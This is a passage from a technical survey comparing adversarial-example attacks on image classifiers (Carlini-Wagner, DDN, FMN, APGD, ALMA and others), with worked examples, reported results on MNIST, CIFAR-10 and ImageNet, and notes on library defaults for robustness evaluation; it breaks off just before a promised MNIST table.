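In a simple example, a linear model classifies two images correctly. On the first, the correct class leads by 0.5 and the slope is 10, so the smallest perturbation is 0.05 and the threshold weight is 0.01. On the second, the lead is 4 and the slope is 2, so the smallest perturbation and the threshold weight are both 2. A weight of 0.1 is more than enough for the first image but moves the second by only 0.1, where the correct class still leads by 3.8. A weight of 3 is enough for both. At that weight, however, plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 perturbs the first image by 0.3 on the first step, six times the minimum. After 60 steps, the search has just succeeded on the second image, while the perturbation of the first is still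 0.09, nearly twice the minimum.

Rony and colleagues measured the same effect on deep networks. They limited the attack to 100 steps, either all at one weight or 25 at each of four weights. They tuned the starting weight and step size for both versions on each dataset, and compared the results with a full search of nine weights and up to 10,000 steps per weight. In the table, success is for the hardest target class of each image, while the distances and times are for untargeted attacks on 1,000 images.

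| Dataset | Search | Success, hardest target | Mean ℓ2, untargeted | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 × 100 | 31.7% | 1.59 | 1.7 s |
| MNIST | 4 × 25 | 69.9% | 1.74 | 1.7 s |
| MNIST | 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 1.40 | 14 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 × 100 | 95.8% | 0.173 | 4.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 × 25 | 98.7% | 0.192 | 3.0 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 0.154 | 30 min |
| ImageNet | 1 × 100 | 66.2% | 0.99 | 4.8 min |
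| ImageNet | 4 × 25 | 80.6% | 1.58 | 6.3 min |
| ImageNet | 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 0.47 | 35 h |

(MNIST is the set of handwritten digits, and ImageNet consists of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The 100% for ImageNet comes from Carlini and Wagner's original paper.)

With one tuned weight, the attack failed on more than two thirds of the digits when the target class was hard. Trying four weights within the same step limit more than doubled its success rate on those targets. On the untargeted task, where a single weight worked for almost every image, the four short runs gave larger mean perturbations on all three datasets, because 25 steps leave little time for the distance term to shrink a perturbation that is larger than needed. The full search did better than both but could use 900 times as many steps, so its advantage comes partly from longer runs. With early stopping, it averaged between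 21,000 and 54,000 gradient computations per image.

The tuned step sizes are also consistent with the problem with black pixels. The best step size on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was 0.01, the smallest option. On MNIST it was 0.1 for the single weight and 0.5 for the four short runs.

### Why ℓ∞ needs a threshold

Gradient descent works poorly when the penalty uses the ℓ∞ norm instead of the squared ℓ2 distance. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient is zero for every other pixel. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The penalty reduces only the first change, while the loss term may increase the second to 0.50. On the next step, the penalty reduces the second change, and the loss term may increase the first. Carlini and Wagner found that the search oscillates in this way and makes almost no progress.

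Their solution was to penalise every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · g(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(0, |δᵢ| − τ).

The threshold τ starts at 1, the full brightness range. If the search succeeds with every change below τ, the threshold drops by a tenth and the next search starts from the perturbation just found. Otherwise the attack stops. For each threshold, c begins at a very low value and doubles until the attack works or c reaches a fixed limit.

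Penalizing only the changes above a threshold τ is close to imposing a hard budget. Changes below τ add no penalty, so the search isn't pushed to make them smaller, and the penalty on changes above τ takes the place of projection. The attack works through a series of shrinking budgets, and its precision depends on the size of the reductions. Even with perfect searches, the final threshold can be up to 11% above the true minimum. Bringing τ down from 1 to 0.013, a typical result on CIFAR-10, takes about 40 reductions, each with its own search over c.

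The technical report by Nicolae and colleagues on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox describes a version of the Carlini-Wagner ℓ∞ attack that replaces the distance penalty with a hard budget. It applies the tanh substitution to the range from x − ε to x + ε, so no value of w can produce a perturbation larger than ε, and then minimises the loss alone. The library's current documentation instead lists a threshold that shrinks by a factor of 0.9 and a weight that grows from 0.00001 to at most 20, which matches the original design. Two studies that used different versions of the library's "Carlini-Wagner ℓ∞" may therefore have solved different problems.

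### The original results

For ℓ2, the main alternative in 2016 was DeepFool, an untargeted method that treats the network as linear, steps to the nearest predicted boundary and repeats. Carlini and Wagner reported mean distances for their attack of 1.36 against DeepFool's 2.11 on MNIST, 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10, and 0.32 against 0.91 on ImageNet. When Rony and colleagues repeated the comparison with other implementations in 2018, the CIFAR-10 means were much closer, at 0.154 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0.180 for DeepFool. On ImageNet, DeepFool had the smaller mean, 0.38 against 0.47, although it failed on 1.5% of the images.

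The ℓ∞ results are more relevant to the choice between penalties and budgets. The strongest competing attack was the iterative gradient sign method, a forerunner of projected gradient descent that takes repeated sign steps within a fixed ε. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε at which it succeeded. Each cell below gives the mean ℓ∞ distance for their attack, followed by that for the iterative gradient sign method.

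| Dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.23 / 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 / 0.0078 | 0.013 / 0.014 | 0.019 / 0.023 |
| ImageNet | 0.004 / 0.004 | 0.006 / 0.010 | 0.01 / 0.03 |

The first ImageNet figure is for untargeted attacks. The penalty attack won most comparisons, with its largest advantage on ImageNet when the target was hard. The fixed-budget method won one, despite the paper's general statement that the new attacks found closer examples on every dataset. The two methods tied at 0.004 because that is one brightness level out of 255, the smallest change that survives rounding. On the photographs, the fixed-budget method was also handicapped by its step size of 1/256, or about 0.004, which is coarse when the distances are 0.008 or 0.014. The penalty attack had a 100% success rate throughout. The fixed-budget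 method succeeded at least 98% of the time and ran about ten times faster.

### What software libraries run by default

Depending on the library, the default settings for the ℓ2 attack give anything from a thorough search to a very brief one. The table compares a copy of the original code, Carlini's *l2 attack*, with the defaults of five libraries: Foolbox, ARES, Torchattacks, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and MindArmour, whose settings appear in MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner*.

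| Implementation | Weights tried | Steps per weight | Most steps per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Foolbox | 9 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| MindSpore | 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| ARES | 4 | 200 | 800 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Torchattacks | 1 | 50 | 50 |

The largest setting allows 1,800 times as many steps as the smallest. A step normally takes two queries, one forward pass and one backward pass, so 90,000 steps require 180,000 queries per image. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox needs somewhat more queries per step because it replaces Adam with a line search that may test several step lengths at each iteration.

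A short search can also end before it reaches a large enough weight. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox starts at c = 0.01, and if it still doubles c after each failure, its tenth weight is 5.12. Some of the digits in the histogram of Rony and colleagues needed weights of up to 32. Their search also started at 0.01 and had only nine steps, so it must have raised c faster than by doubling. Torchattacks does not search and uses c = 1 for every image. According to its documentation, the default weight rarely produces adversarial images, and a higher one "like 1" is recommended. The default is already 1, so the warning probably dates from an earlier version.

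Implementations also differ in when they stop a run early. Carlini's code can optionally end a run when the objective no longer improves. According to its documentation, Foolbox ends a run as soon as it finds an adversarial example. If the documentation is literally correct, Foolbox would skip the phase in which the distance term shrinks the first successful perturbation, and its perturbations would be larger than the step limit suggests.

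Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, suggest fixing c to speed up the attack. They also warn that a good benchmark result may reflect a weak attack implementation rather than a robust model, and ask researchers to report the library version and every parameter value. Without those values, it is hard to interpret a comparison in which the penalty method gives larger perturbations than a budget method. On ImageNet, reducing the full search to four weights with 25 steps each more than tripled the same attack's mean distance.

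## Experiments with budgets that are searched or shrunk

An attacker who wants a small perturbation can search for the right budget ε instead of the right penalty weight c. The attacker can run a fixed-budget attack several times, lowering ε after each success and raising it after each failure, or change ε at every step of a single run. Unlike c, ε is a distance, so a tester can choose a sensible range and precision for the search beforehand.

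### Repeating a fixed-budget attack

Running an attack at many budgets is practical only if the attack does not need retuning for each one. Ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) needs a step size, and a step that suits ε = 8/255 is too coarse for 1/255. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) removed this setting in their attack Auto-PGD (APGD). They also objected that the loss in ordinary PGD levels off after a few steps, however many remain, and that the method does not adjust when progress stops.

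Each APGD step begins with an ordinary projected step from the current image x_k to a trial point z. The attack then moves to

x_{k+1} = Π(x_k + 0.75 (z − x_k) + 0.25 (x_k − x_{k−1})),

which combines three quarters of the new step with one quarter of the previous one. The step size starts at 2ε, enough to cross the whole budget at once. APGD reviews it at checkpoints, which in a 100-step run fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also does so if the previous checkpoint left the step size alone and the best loss has not improved since. After a halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. The large early steps explore the budget, and the later ones, which can be as short as ε/128, refine the best point.

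Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD that differed in step size and momentum, using 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. APGD reduced accuracy more than the best of the six on 32 networks with the cross-entropy loss and on 37 with the margin loss.

In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) turned APGD into a minimum-norm attack by running a separate binary search for each image. The first run used ε = 16/255, the middle of a range from 0 to 32/255, and each of four further runs halved the remaining range. On 128 CIFAR-10 photographs, the median distance was 0.062 after each of the first three runs and 0.054 after the fourth and fifth. These medians are consistent with an image on which APGD succeeds at 16/255, fails at 8/255 and 12/255, succeeds at 14/255 and fails at 13/255. Five runs locate the minimum only to within 1/255, or about 0.004. Mura and colleagues'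 own attack, which adjusts ε during a single run, reached a median of 0.053 on the same images. That value lies between 13/255 and 14/255, so a finer search with APGD might have matched it. The difference in time is clearer, with the single run taking about 5 seconds and the five APGD runs taking 18 to 20 seconds.

A binary search also assumes that an attack that succeeds at one ε will succeed at every larger one. This is true of a perfect attack, because a larger budget contains the smaller one, but real attacks can violate it. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, saw a related failure in an ℓ1 version of APGD on an ImageNet network. With the ℓ1 budget alone, the attack fooled the network on 63.5% of images. When they also limited the change to each pixel value to 32/255, the success rate rose to 78.75%, although the extra limit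 only rules out perturbations. The two conditions used different projection routines, which may explain part of the gap. If an attack fails at one ε but would have succeeded at a smaller one, a binary search misses the smaller one, because it discards every budget below a failure.

### DDN step by step

The attack that Rony and colleagues published in 2018, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), changes ε at every step. It starts from the original image with ε = 1 and repeats five operations:

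1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the current image, with its sign reversed for a targeted attack.
2. Rescale the gradient to length α and add it to δ.
3. Multiply ε by 1 − γ if the current image already fools the model, and by 1 + γ if it does not.
4. Rescale δ to length ε.
5. Clip every pixel to the valid range.

The attack returns the smallest successful perturbation it has found. The fourth operation projects the perturbation onto a sphere, so it lengthens short perturbations as well as shortening long ones.

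Suppose the correct class leads by 1 and the lead falls by 4 per unit of distance, as in the linear classifier used earlier. The smallest perturbation then has length 0.25. With γ = 0.05, DDN proceeds as follows.

| Step | ε | Lead of the correct class | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0500 | −3.20 | fooled |
| 2 | 0.9975 | −2.99 | fooled |
| 3 | 0.9476 | −2.79 | fooled |
| 28 | 0.2629 | −0.051 | fooled |
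| 29 | 0.2497 | 0.001 | correct |
| 30 | 0.2622 | −0.049 | fooled |
| 31 | 0.2491 | 0.004 | correct |
| 32 | 0.2615 | −0.046 | fooled |
| 68 | 0.2500 | −0.0001 | fooled |

The first step raises ε because the original image does not fool the model. The next 27 steps lower it to roughly the right size. Then ε alternates between the two sides of the boundary, and each pair of steps multiplies it by (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ², or 0.9975. This slow drift lets the search settle on ε more precisely than 5% steps would suggest.

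In a linear classifier the gradient always points the same way, so only the length of δ changes, but on a deep network its direction also has to improve. Rony and colleagues start the step size α at 1 and lower it along a cosine curve to 0.01. A typical CIFAR-10 perturbation has a length of about 0.15, so the first steps almost replace its direction, while the last ones turn it only slightly.

They chose γ so that 100 steps could reach the smallest change an 8-bit image can store. Changing one pixel value by one level gives a perturbation of length 1/255, and a length just below 1.5/255, or about 0.006, still rounds down to it. Multiplying 1 by 0.95 a hundred times gives almost exactly 1.5/255. For 1,000 steps, a γ of about 0.005 would be enough by the same calculation, but they kept 0.05 throughout.

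### DDN against the Carlini-Wagner attack

Rony and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset. In the table, CW stands for the Carlini-Wagner attack and is followed by the number of weights and the steps per weight. The mean covers only successful attacks, while the median counts each failure as the distance to a uniform grey image. The gradient counts are averages because some runs stopped early.

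| Dataset | Attack | Success | Mean ℓ2 | Median ℓ2 | Gradients | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CW 4 × 25 | 100% | 1.738 | 1.740 | 100 | 1.7 s |
| MNIST | CW 1 × 100 | 99.4% | 1.592 | 1.641 | 100 | 1.7 s |
| MNIST | CW 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 1.396 | 1.412 | 54,007 | 14 min |
| MNIST | DeepFool | 75.4% | 1.969 | 2.291 | 98 | – |
| MNIST | DDN 100 | 100% | 1.456 | 1.451 | 100 | 1.5 s |
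| MNIST | DDN 300 | 100% | 1.436 | 1.439 | 300 | 4.5 s |
| MNIST | DDN 1,000 | 100% | 1.424 | 1.434 | 1,000 | 15 s |
| CIFAR-10 | CW 4 × 25 | 100% | 0.192 | 0.154 | 60 | 3.0 s |
| CIFAR-10 | CW 1 × 100 | 99.8% | 0.173 | 0.162 | 91 | 4.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 | CW 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 0.154 | 0.145 | 36,009 | 30 min |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 99.7% | 0.180 | 0.150 | 25 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN 100 | 100% | 0.150 | 0.133 | 100 | 4.7 s |
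| CIFAR-10 | DDN 300 | 100% | 0.149 | 0.132 | 300 | 14 s |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN 1,000 | 100% | 0.148 | 0.132 | 1,000 | 48 s |
| ImageNet | CW 4 × 25 | 100% | 1.581 | 1.338 | 63 | 6.3 min |
| ImageNet | CW 1 × 100 | 100% | 0.986 | 0.959 | 48 | 4.8 min |
| ImageNet | CW 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 0.469 | 0.398 | 21,309 | 35 h |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 98.5% | 0.380 | 0.266 | 41 | – |
| ImageNet | DDN 100 | 99.6% | 0.383 | 0.323 | 100 | 9.9 min |
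| ImageNet | DDN 300 | 100% | 0.375 | 0.321 | 300 | 30 min |
| ImageNet | DDN 1,000 | 100% | 0.362 | 0.319 | 1,000 | 1.6 h |

When both attacks had at most 100 steps, DDN gave smaller perturbations on all three datasets. With its full search, the penalty attack gave perturbations 2% smaller than DDN's on MNIST and slightly larger on CIFAR-10, while on ImageNet its mean was 30% above that of DDN with 1,000 steps. Both problems have the same optimum in theory, so the differences must come from the search. Early stopping may have contributed, because the penalty attack's ImageNet runs used fewer than a quarter of their 90,000 allowed steps.

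On CIFAR-10, cutting the weight search to four runs of 25 steps gave a larger mean perturbation than using a single weight for 100 steps, but a slightly smaller median, so the shorter search hurt results on a minority of images.

DeepFool's median on ImageNet is lower than DDN's, probably in part because of rounding. Rony and colleagues rounded DDN's images to 256 brightness levels at every iteration, and they describe this step only for DDN. A perturbation of length 0.32 spread evenly over the 268,203 pixel values of their ImageNet inputs would change each value by about a sixth of a level, and rounding would erase it. DDN therefore has to concentrate the change on fewer values.

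The targeted results follow the same pattern. For each image's hardest target class, the full penalty search and DDN with 1,000 steps had mean perturbation sizes of 2.537 and 2.535 on MNIST, and 0.391 and 0.405 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet the means were 2.22 and 1.22, but the first comes from Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper, which used different images. With one weight and 100 steps, the penalty attack's mean for the hardest targets on MNIST was 2.61, almost the same as DDN's 2.60. However, the penalty attack's mean includes only the digits on which it succeeded, less than a third of the total, while DDN succeeded on all of them.

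A second comparison included adversarially trained networks. Each cell gives the mean ℓ2 distance, and the last column uses only the smallest perturbation that DDN, the penalty attack or DeepFool found for each image.

| Network | CW 9 × 10,000 | DDN 1,000 | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 1.396 | 1.424 | 1.378 |
| MNIST, Mądry's training | 2.081 | 1.844 | 1.692 |
| MNIST, trained on DDN examples | 2.518 | 2.487 | 2.450 |
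| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.128 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry's training | 0.691 | 0.673 | 0.660 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on DDN examples | 0.886 | 0.869 | 0.860 |

The penalty attack did better on both standard networks, while DDN did better on all four adversarially trained ones. (The standard CIFAR-10 network here is larger than the one in the first comparison, where DDN won.) The largest gap is on Mądry's MNIST network. DDN failed on 0.4% of those digits, but its median, which includes the failures, was also lower, at 1.90 against 2.11. DDN still often missed the nearest adversarial example, since the best of the three attacks on each digit averaged 8% less than DDN. The penalty attack may do worse on adversarially trained networks because they often need a larger penalty weight, so a search that starts at c = 0.01 spends more of its nine runs on weights that fail.

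The boundary projection attack in *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) also avoids a penalty weight. It first moves quickly toward the decision boundary, then moves along it while reducing the distance from the original input.

### Other norms: FMN and HO-FMN

DDN works only in ℓ2. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞ with an attack they call FMN. Until it finds its first adversarial example, FMN sets the budget by treating the network as linear:

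ε = ‖δ‖ + lead / (dual norm of the lead's gradient).

For the two-input classifier with a lead of 1 and a gradient of (4, −3), the first estimate gives the exact answers, 1/5 in ℓ2, 1/7 in ℓ∞ and 1/4 in ℓ1. DDN needed 28 steps to reach the right region in the example above. On a deep network the estimate is approximate, but the attacker still doesn't have to choose a starting ε.

After the first success, FMN lowers and raises ε as DDN does, but it shrinks the factor γ to 0.0001 during the run to damp the oscillation. After a successful step, it also caps ε at the smallest successful distance so far. FMN uses the lead as its loss instead of cross-entropy. It shortens δ when δ exceeds the budget but never stretches it, because stretching a perturbation to length ε at every step hinders the search in sparse norms. In ℓ0, the projection keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero.

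Pintor and colleagues allowed each attack 1,000 forward passes per run. They reported results both with one setting for a whole dataset and with the best of up to 16 runs for each image. The table lists the median ℓ2 distance for untargeted attacks, with the dataset-wide setting first.

| Network | CW | DDN | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 1.63 / 1.49 | 1.47 / 1.46 | 1.61 / 1.41 |
| MNIST, Mądry's training | 5.15 / 4.22 | 2.01 / 1.71 | 1.42 / 1.23 |
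| MNIST, trained on DDN examples | 3.71 / 2.78 | 2.62 / 2.56 | 2.61 / 2.50 |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry's training | 0.86 / 0.67 | 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.67 / 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, training with extra data | 1.00 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.74 / 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, trained on DDN examples | 0.99 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.91 |

Tuning for each image helped the penalty attack most. On CIFAR-10, tuning removed most of the gap, and on the last network all three attacks tied. On Mądry's MNIST network, the penalty attack's perturbations were still more than three times as long as FMN's. The query limit put the penalty attack at a disadvantage, because 1,000 forward passes allow only four full runs of 250 steps, enough to test four of the nine planned weights.

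FMN's widest margins over rival minimum-norm attacks were in ℓ1. With one setting for the whole dataset, its median perturbation on Mądry's MNIST network was 4.18. The boundary-following attack from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) had a median of 49.83, although tuning it for each image cut that to 5.81. FMN also did better than PGD with a fixed ℓ2 budget of 0.15 on two undefended ImageNet networks, succeeding on about 66% of images compared with about 62% for PGD.

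FMN was less successful against strong defences in ℓ∞. Mura and colleagues ran it with its original settings on 12 adversarially trained networks, and every network kept a higher accuracy under FMN than under the better of two APGD versions. Their method, HO-FMN, chooses FMN's components separately for each network from three losses, three optimisers and two rules for lowering the step size, which give 12 usable combinations. For each combination, it tries 32 configurations of settings such as the learning rate and momentum, using a statistical model of the median distance to guide the search.

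The tuned attack reduced accuracy further than APGD on all three ImageNet networks and on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 networks. The CIFAR-10 count uses whichever of three tuned combinations did best on the test images. With only the combination that ranked first during tuning, the tuned attack did better than APGD on four networks, worse on four and the same on one. APGD also benefited from a choice between two loss functions. Tuning one combination took about 263 seconds, and the tuned attack then took 13 to 15 seconds less per batch of 128 images than the five-run APGD search. Tuning therefore saves time overall only after roughly 2,400 images.

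HO-FMN also tunes weight decay, which pulls δ towards zero at every step and so acts as a distance penalty inside a budget method. Its effect here is slight, at most about 5% of the sign step with plain gradient descent when the changes are near 0.05.

### Optimising inside the constraints or clipping afterwards

DDN and FMN enforce the budget at every step. An attack that searches without a limit and clips the result only at the end can miss a perturbation that would work. Suppose the correct class leads by 1, and each unit of change lowers the lead by 4 in the first pixel and by 3 in the second. The smallest ℓ1 perturbation changes only the first pixel, by 0.25. If no pixel may change by more than 0.2, clipping this perturbation leaves a lead of 0.2, and the attack fails. A search that respects the limit from the start changes the first pixel by 0.2 and the second by 0.067, which brings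 the lead to zero with a total change of 0.267.

Shirian and colleagues measured this difference on 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, with an ℓ1 budget of 4 and a limit of 16/255 on the change to each pixel value. Their projection finds the nearest perturbation that satisfies the budget, the limit and the valid pixel range together. It subtracts the same amount from the size of every change and clips each result to its limits, using bisection to find the right amount.

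| Attack | Clipping afterwards | Projection at every step |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| FMN | 3.8% | 91.9% |

The two attacks succeed equally often when they can redistribute the change, but FMN almost always fails when its perturbations are clipped. This is probably because a minimum-norm attack stops just past the decision boundary, so removing any part of the perturbation moves the image back across it. APGD uses its whole budget to push further into the wrong class, so its images can lose some of the perturbation and stay misclassified. A tester who clips the output of a penalty attack to a given ε would probably see a similar drop in success and underrate the attack. Counting the images whose distance is already below ε avoids this problem.

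Croce and Hein (2021) found in *Mind the Box* that earlier ℓ1 attacks were weaker than necessary because they did not treat the ℓ1 budget and the 0-to-1 range of pixel values as a single constraint. Projecting exactly onto the set of images that satisfy both limits gave better results.

### Small perturbations that transfer

An attacker without access to a model's gradients can craft a perturbation on a different model and hope that it transfers. *HORNET* (Wu, Cinà and colleagues, 2025) searches for the smallest ε at which this works. The method runs a fixed-budget attack on a source model, tries the result on the target and doubles ε until the target misclassifies the image, then narrows the range by binary search. It makes about 20 tries on the target in total. If an image needs 13/255 in ℓ∞, the method fails at 1, 2, 4 and 8 and succeeds at 16 (all over 255), then fails at 12 and succeeds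 at 14 and 13, which takes eight tries. In the paper's experiments, most of the gain came within the first five to seven tries.

HORNET's search around PGD transferred from an undefended CIFAR-10 network to four defended ones for 98.1% of images on average. A coarser search with a step of 0.02 in ε reached 75.2%. The Carlini-Wagner attack transferred for at most 5.2% of images on any target, and FMN for at most 5.3%. The comparison favours HORNET because the minimum-norm attacks received no feedback from the target. Carlini and Wagner's confidence parameter κ, which can make a penalty attack transfer, would have been a natural addition.

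When the source and target were the same network, the order changed. Wu and colleagues used a score that equals 1 when an attack's robustness curve matches the best curve from all the attacks combined. FMN, which changes its budget during the run, scored 0.97. PGD with a search over budgets scored 0.70, only slightly better than the penalty-based Carlini-Wagner attack at 0.67.

### What else changes with the formulation

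These comparisons pit complete attacks against each other, and the attacks differ in more than how they control size.

| Attack | Loss | Step rule | Control of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | margin loss | Adam, on the tanh variable | weighted squared distance |
| APGD | cross-entropy or a margin-type loss | momentum, step halved at checkpoints | fixed budget |
| DDN | cross-entropy | gradient of set length, cosine decay | sphere of changing radius |
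| FMN | lead of the correct class | gradient of set length, cosine decay | changing budget |

The choice of loss can matter more than the step rule. On their 43 networks, Croce and Hein measured an average accuracy of 54.8% under the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy and 50.4% with the margin loss. Replacing the fixed step with APGD lowered each figure by only about one point. Cross-entropy fails badly on networks with very large scores, where its gradient can round to zero. Croce and Hein proposed a loss that divides the lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect. The combination that won most often in HO-FMN uses this kind of loss and is otherwise close to the original FMN. HO-FMN's tuning lowered the measured accuracy on the CIFAR-10 networks by two to four points without changing the formulation.

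Tuning was also uneven, and it did not always favor DDN. Rony and colleagues tried 35 combinations of learning rate and weight for each short version of the penalty attack on each dataset, but used the same DDN settings throughout.

A cleaner experiment would give the penalty and the budget the same loss, optimiser, starting point and number of steps. Gradient normalisation is harder to hold constant, because it changes the effect of the penalty's weight, c. If the loss gradient is always scaled to length 1, the weighted loss has a gradient of length c, while the gradient of the squared distance is twice as long as the perturbation δ. The two balance when δ has length c/2, on any network, as long as the model still classifies the image correctly. Choosing c then amounts to choosing a budget, with a weight of 0.5 corresponding to a length of 0.25.

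## Experiments with weights that adjust themselves

DDN and FMN adjust their distance budget during a single run, and a penalty attack can adjust its weight, c, in the same way. It raises c while the model classifies the example correctly and lowers it once the model misclassifies the example, so it doesn't have to restart the search for every value of c. Several such attacks build on the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for constrained optimisation.

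### The augmented Lagrangian method

The method combines a Lagrange multiplier with a squared penalty. For the linear classifier used earlier, with squared distance t² and a lead of 1 − 4t, the function to minimise is

t² + μ(1 − 4t) + (ρ/2)(1 − 4t)²,

where μ is the multiplier and ρ is called the penalty parameter. (This form applies up to the boundary.) The method minimises the function over t, then adds ρ times the remaining lead to μ, and repeats. If the lead has not shrunk enough since the last round, it also multiplies ρ by a fixed factor, typically between 2 and 100. Starting from μ = 0 with ρ = 1, the first three rounds are:

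| Round | μ | t | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2222 | 0.1111 |
| 2 | 0.1111 | 0.2469 | 0.0123 |
| 3 | 0.1235 | 0.2497 | 0.0014 |

The multiplier approaches its theoretical optimum of 0.125, and t approaches the true minimum of 0.25, while ρ stays at 1. Without a multiplier, a squared penalty would need ρ = 91 to get as close to 0.25 as the third round does. The curvature of the objective would then differ between directions by a factor of 729, compared with 9 at ρ = 1, which would make gradient descent much slower.

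All three rounds stop just short of the boundary, so the classifier is still correct. An attack therefore has to aim for a slightly negative lead, or occasionally overshoot the boundary and keep the successful example closest to the original input.

### ALMA step by step

Rony and colleagues applied the method to adversarial examples in 2020 with an attack called ALMA. They found the textbook version too slow because each round needs a nearly complete minimisation and a rule for ending it, while a typical attack has only a few hundred steps in total. ALMA instead updates the multiplier at every gradient step.

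Its constraint is a scaled version of the lead:

d = (score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

If the scores are 6, 4 and 1 and the first class is correct, d is 2/5, or 0.4. Like Croce and Hein's loss, d does not depend on the scale of the scores. It is at most 1 and is negative only when the model is wrong.

Each step then works as follows:

1. Compute d for the current image.
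2. Estimate a new multiplier from d, ρ and the old multiplier.
3. Average the estimate with the old multiplier, and keep the result between 10⁻⁶ and 10¹².
4. Take a gradient step on the distance plus the penalty term, and clip the pixels to the valid range.
5. Every ten steps, multiply ρ by 1.2 if the attack has never succeeded and d has not fallen by at least 5% since the last check.

At the end, the attack returns the closest adversarial example from the whole run.

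The estimate in the second operation is the slope of the penalty term:

μ + 2μρd + ρ²d²/2 if d ≥ 0, and μ / (1 − ρd)² if d < 0.

With μ = ρ = 1, a correct classification at d = 0.4 gives a multiplier estimate of 1.88, and an error at d = −0.4 gives 0.51. Without averaging, the multiplier μ would rise from 1 to about 393 if d stayed at 0.4 for ten steps. If each step instead kept nine tenths of the old multiplier and added one tenth of the estimate, μ would reach only about 2.3.

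Rony and colleagues saw such spikes when they attacked a single handwritten digit. After each spike, the penalty term dominated the objective and made the perturbation larger. The final ℓ2 distance was 2.13 without averaging and 1.71 with it, about 20% less. One digit is too little evidence to estimate the average benefit, but the arithmetic above suggests that instability is a general risk.

The choice of penalty function also matters. One function had been more reliable in an earlier comparison of augmented Lagrangian methods, but Rony and colleagues did not use it because its slope was too gentle. With that function, the multiplier rose slowly, no adversarial example appeared, and the fifth operation raised ρ. A higher ρ makes success more likely but tends to leave a larger final perturbation.

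ALMA sets the initial step size separately for each image, so that the first step changes the distance by a chosen amount, 0.1 for ℓ2 and 0.5 for ℓ1. The step size stays constant until the attack first succeeds, then decays to a hundredth of its initial value. This lets the attack cross the boundary with large steps and then reduce the distance with smaller ones.

### Results in ℓ2

Rony and colleagues tested ALMA on four networks for MNIST, three for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. They used the whole MNIST test set and 1,000 images from each of the other datasets. The next table gives the median ℓ2 distance and the average number of forward passes per image, as geometric means over the three networks for each dataset. Every attack listed succeeded on more than 99% of images. FAB, an attack by Croce and Hein, treats the network as linear at each step and projects onto the predicted boundary.

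| Attack | CIFAR-10 median | Forward passes | ImageNet median | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW 9 × 1,000 | 0.40 | 7,976 | 0.57 | 7,248 |
| CW 9 × 10,000 | 0.40 | 78,081 | 0.57 | 67,479 |
| DDN 1,000 | 0.42 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| FMN 1,000 | 0.40 | 1,000 | 0.36 | 1,000 |
| FAB 100 | 0.41 | 201 | 0.35 | 1,810 |
| APGD with a search over ε | 0.38 | 5,345 | 0.34 | 6,096 |
| ALMA 100 | 0.40 | 100 | 0.38 | 100 |
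| ALMA 1,000 | 0.38 | 1,000 | 0.35 | 1,000 |

(FAB also needs about 1,000 backward passes per CIFAR-10 image. The other attacks use about as many backward passes as forward ones.)

With 100 steps, ALMA matched the Carlini-Wagner attack's full search on CIFAR-10 and gave much smaller perturbations on ImageNet. On the undefended ImageNet network, the median perturbation was 0.10 for ALMA and 0.21 for the full search. The full search gained nothing from having ten times as many steps per weight, so a lack of steps does not explain its larger perturbations.

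ALMA, which adjusts a weight, and APGD, which searches over budgets, reached almost the same distances. Both use a scaled lead as their loss, while DDN uses cross-entropy. APGD needed five to six times as many passes as ALMA, and its search located each budget only to within 0.01, which is as large as its advantage on ImageNet. These results suggest that the Carlini-Wagner attack's weakness lies in how it searches, since ALMA also weighs distance against misclassification and did about as well as APGD, the best budget method.

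The MNIST results vary more. The table lists median ℓ2 distances for each network.

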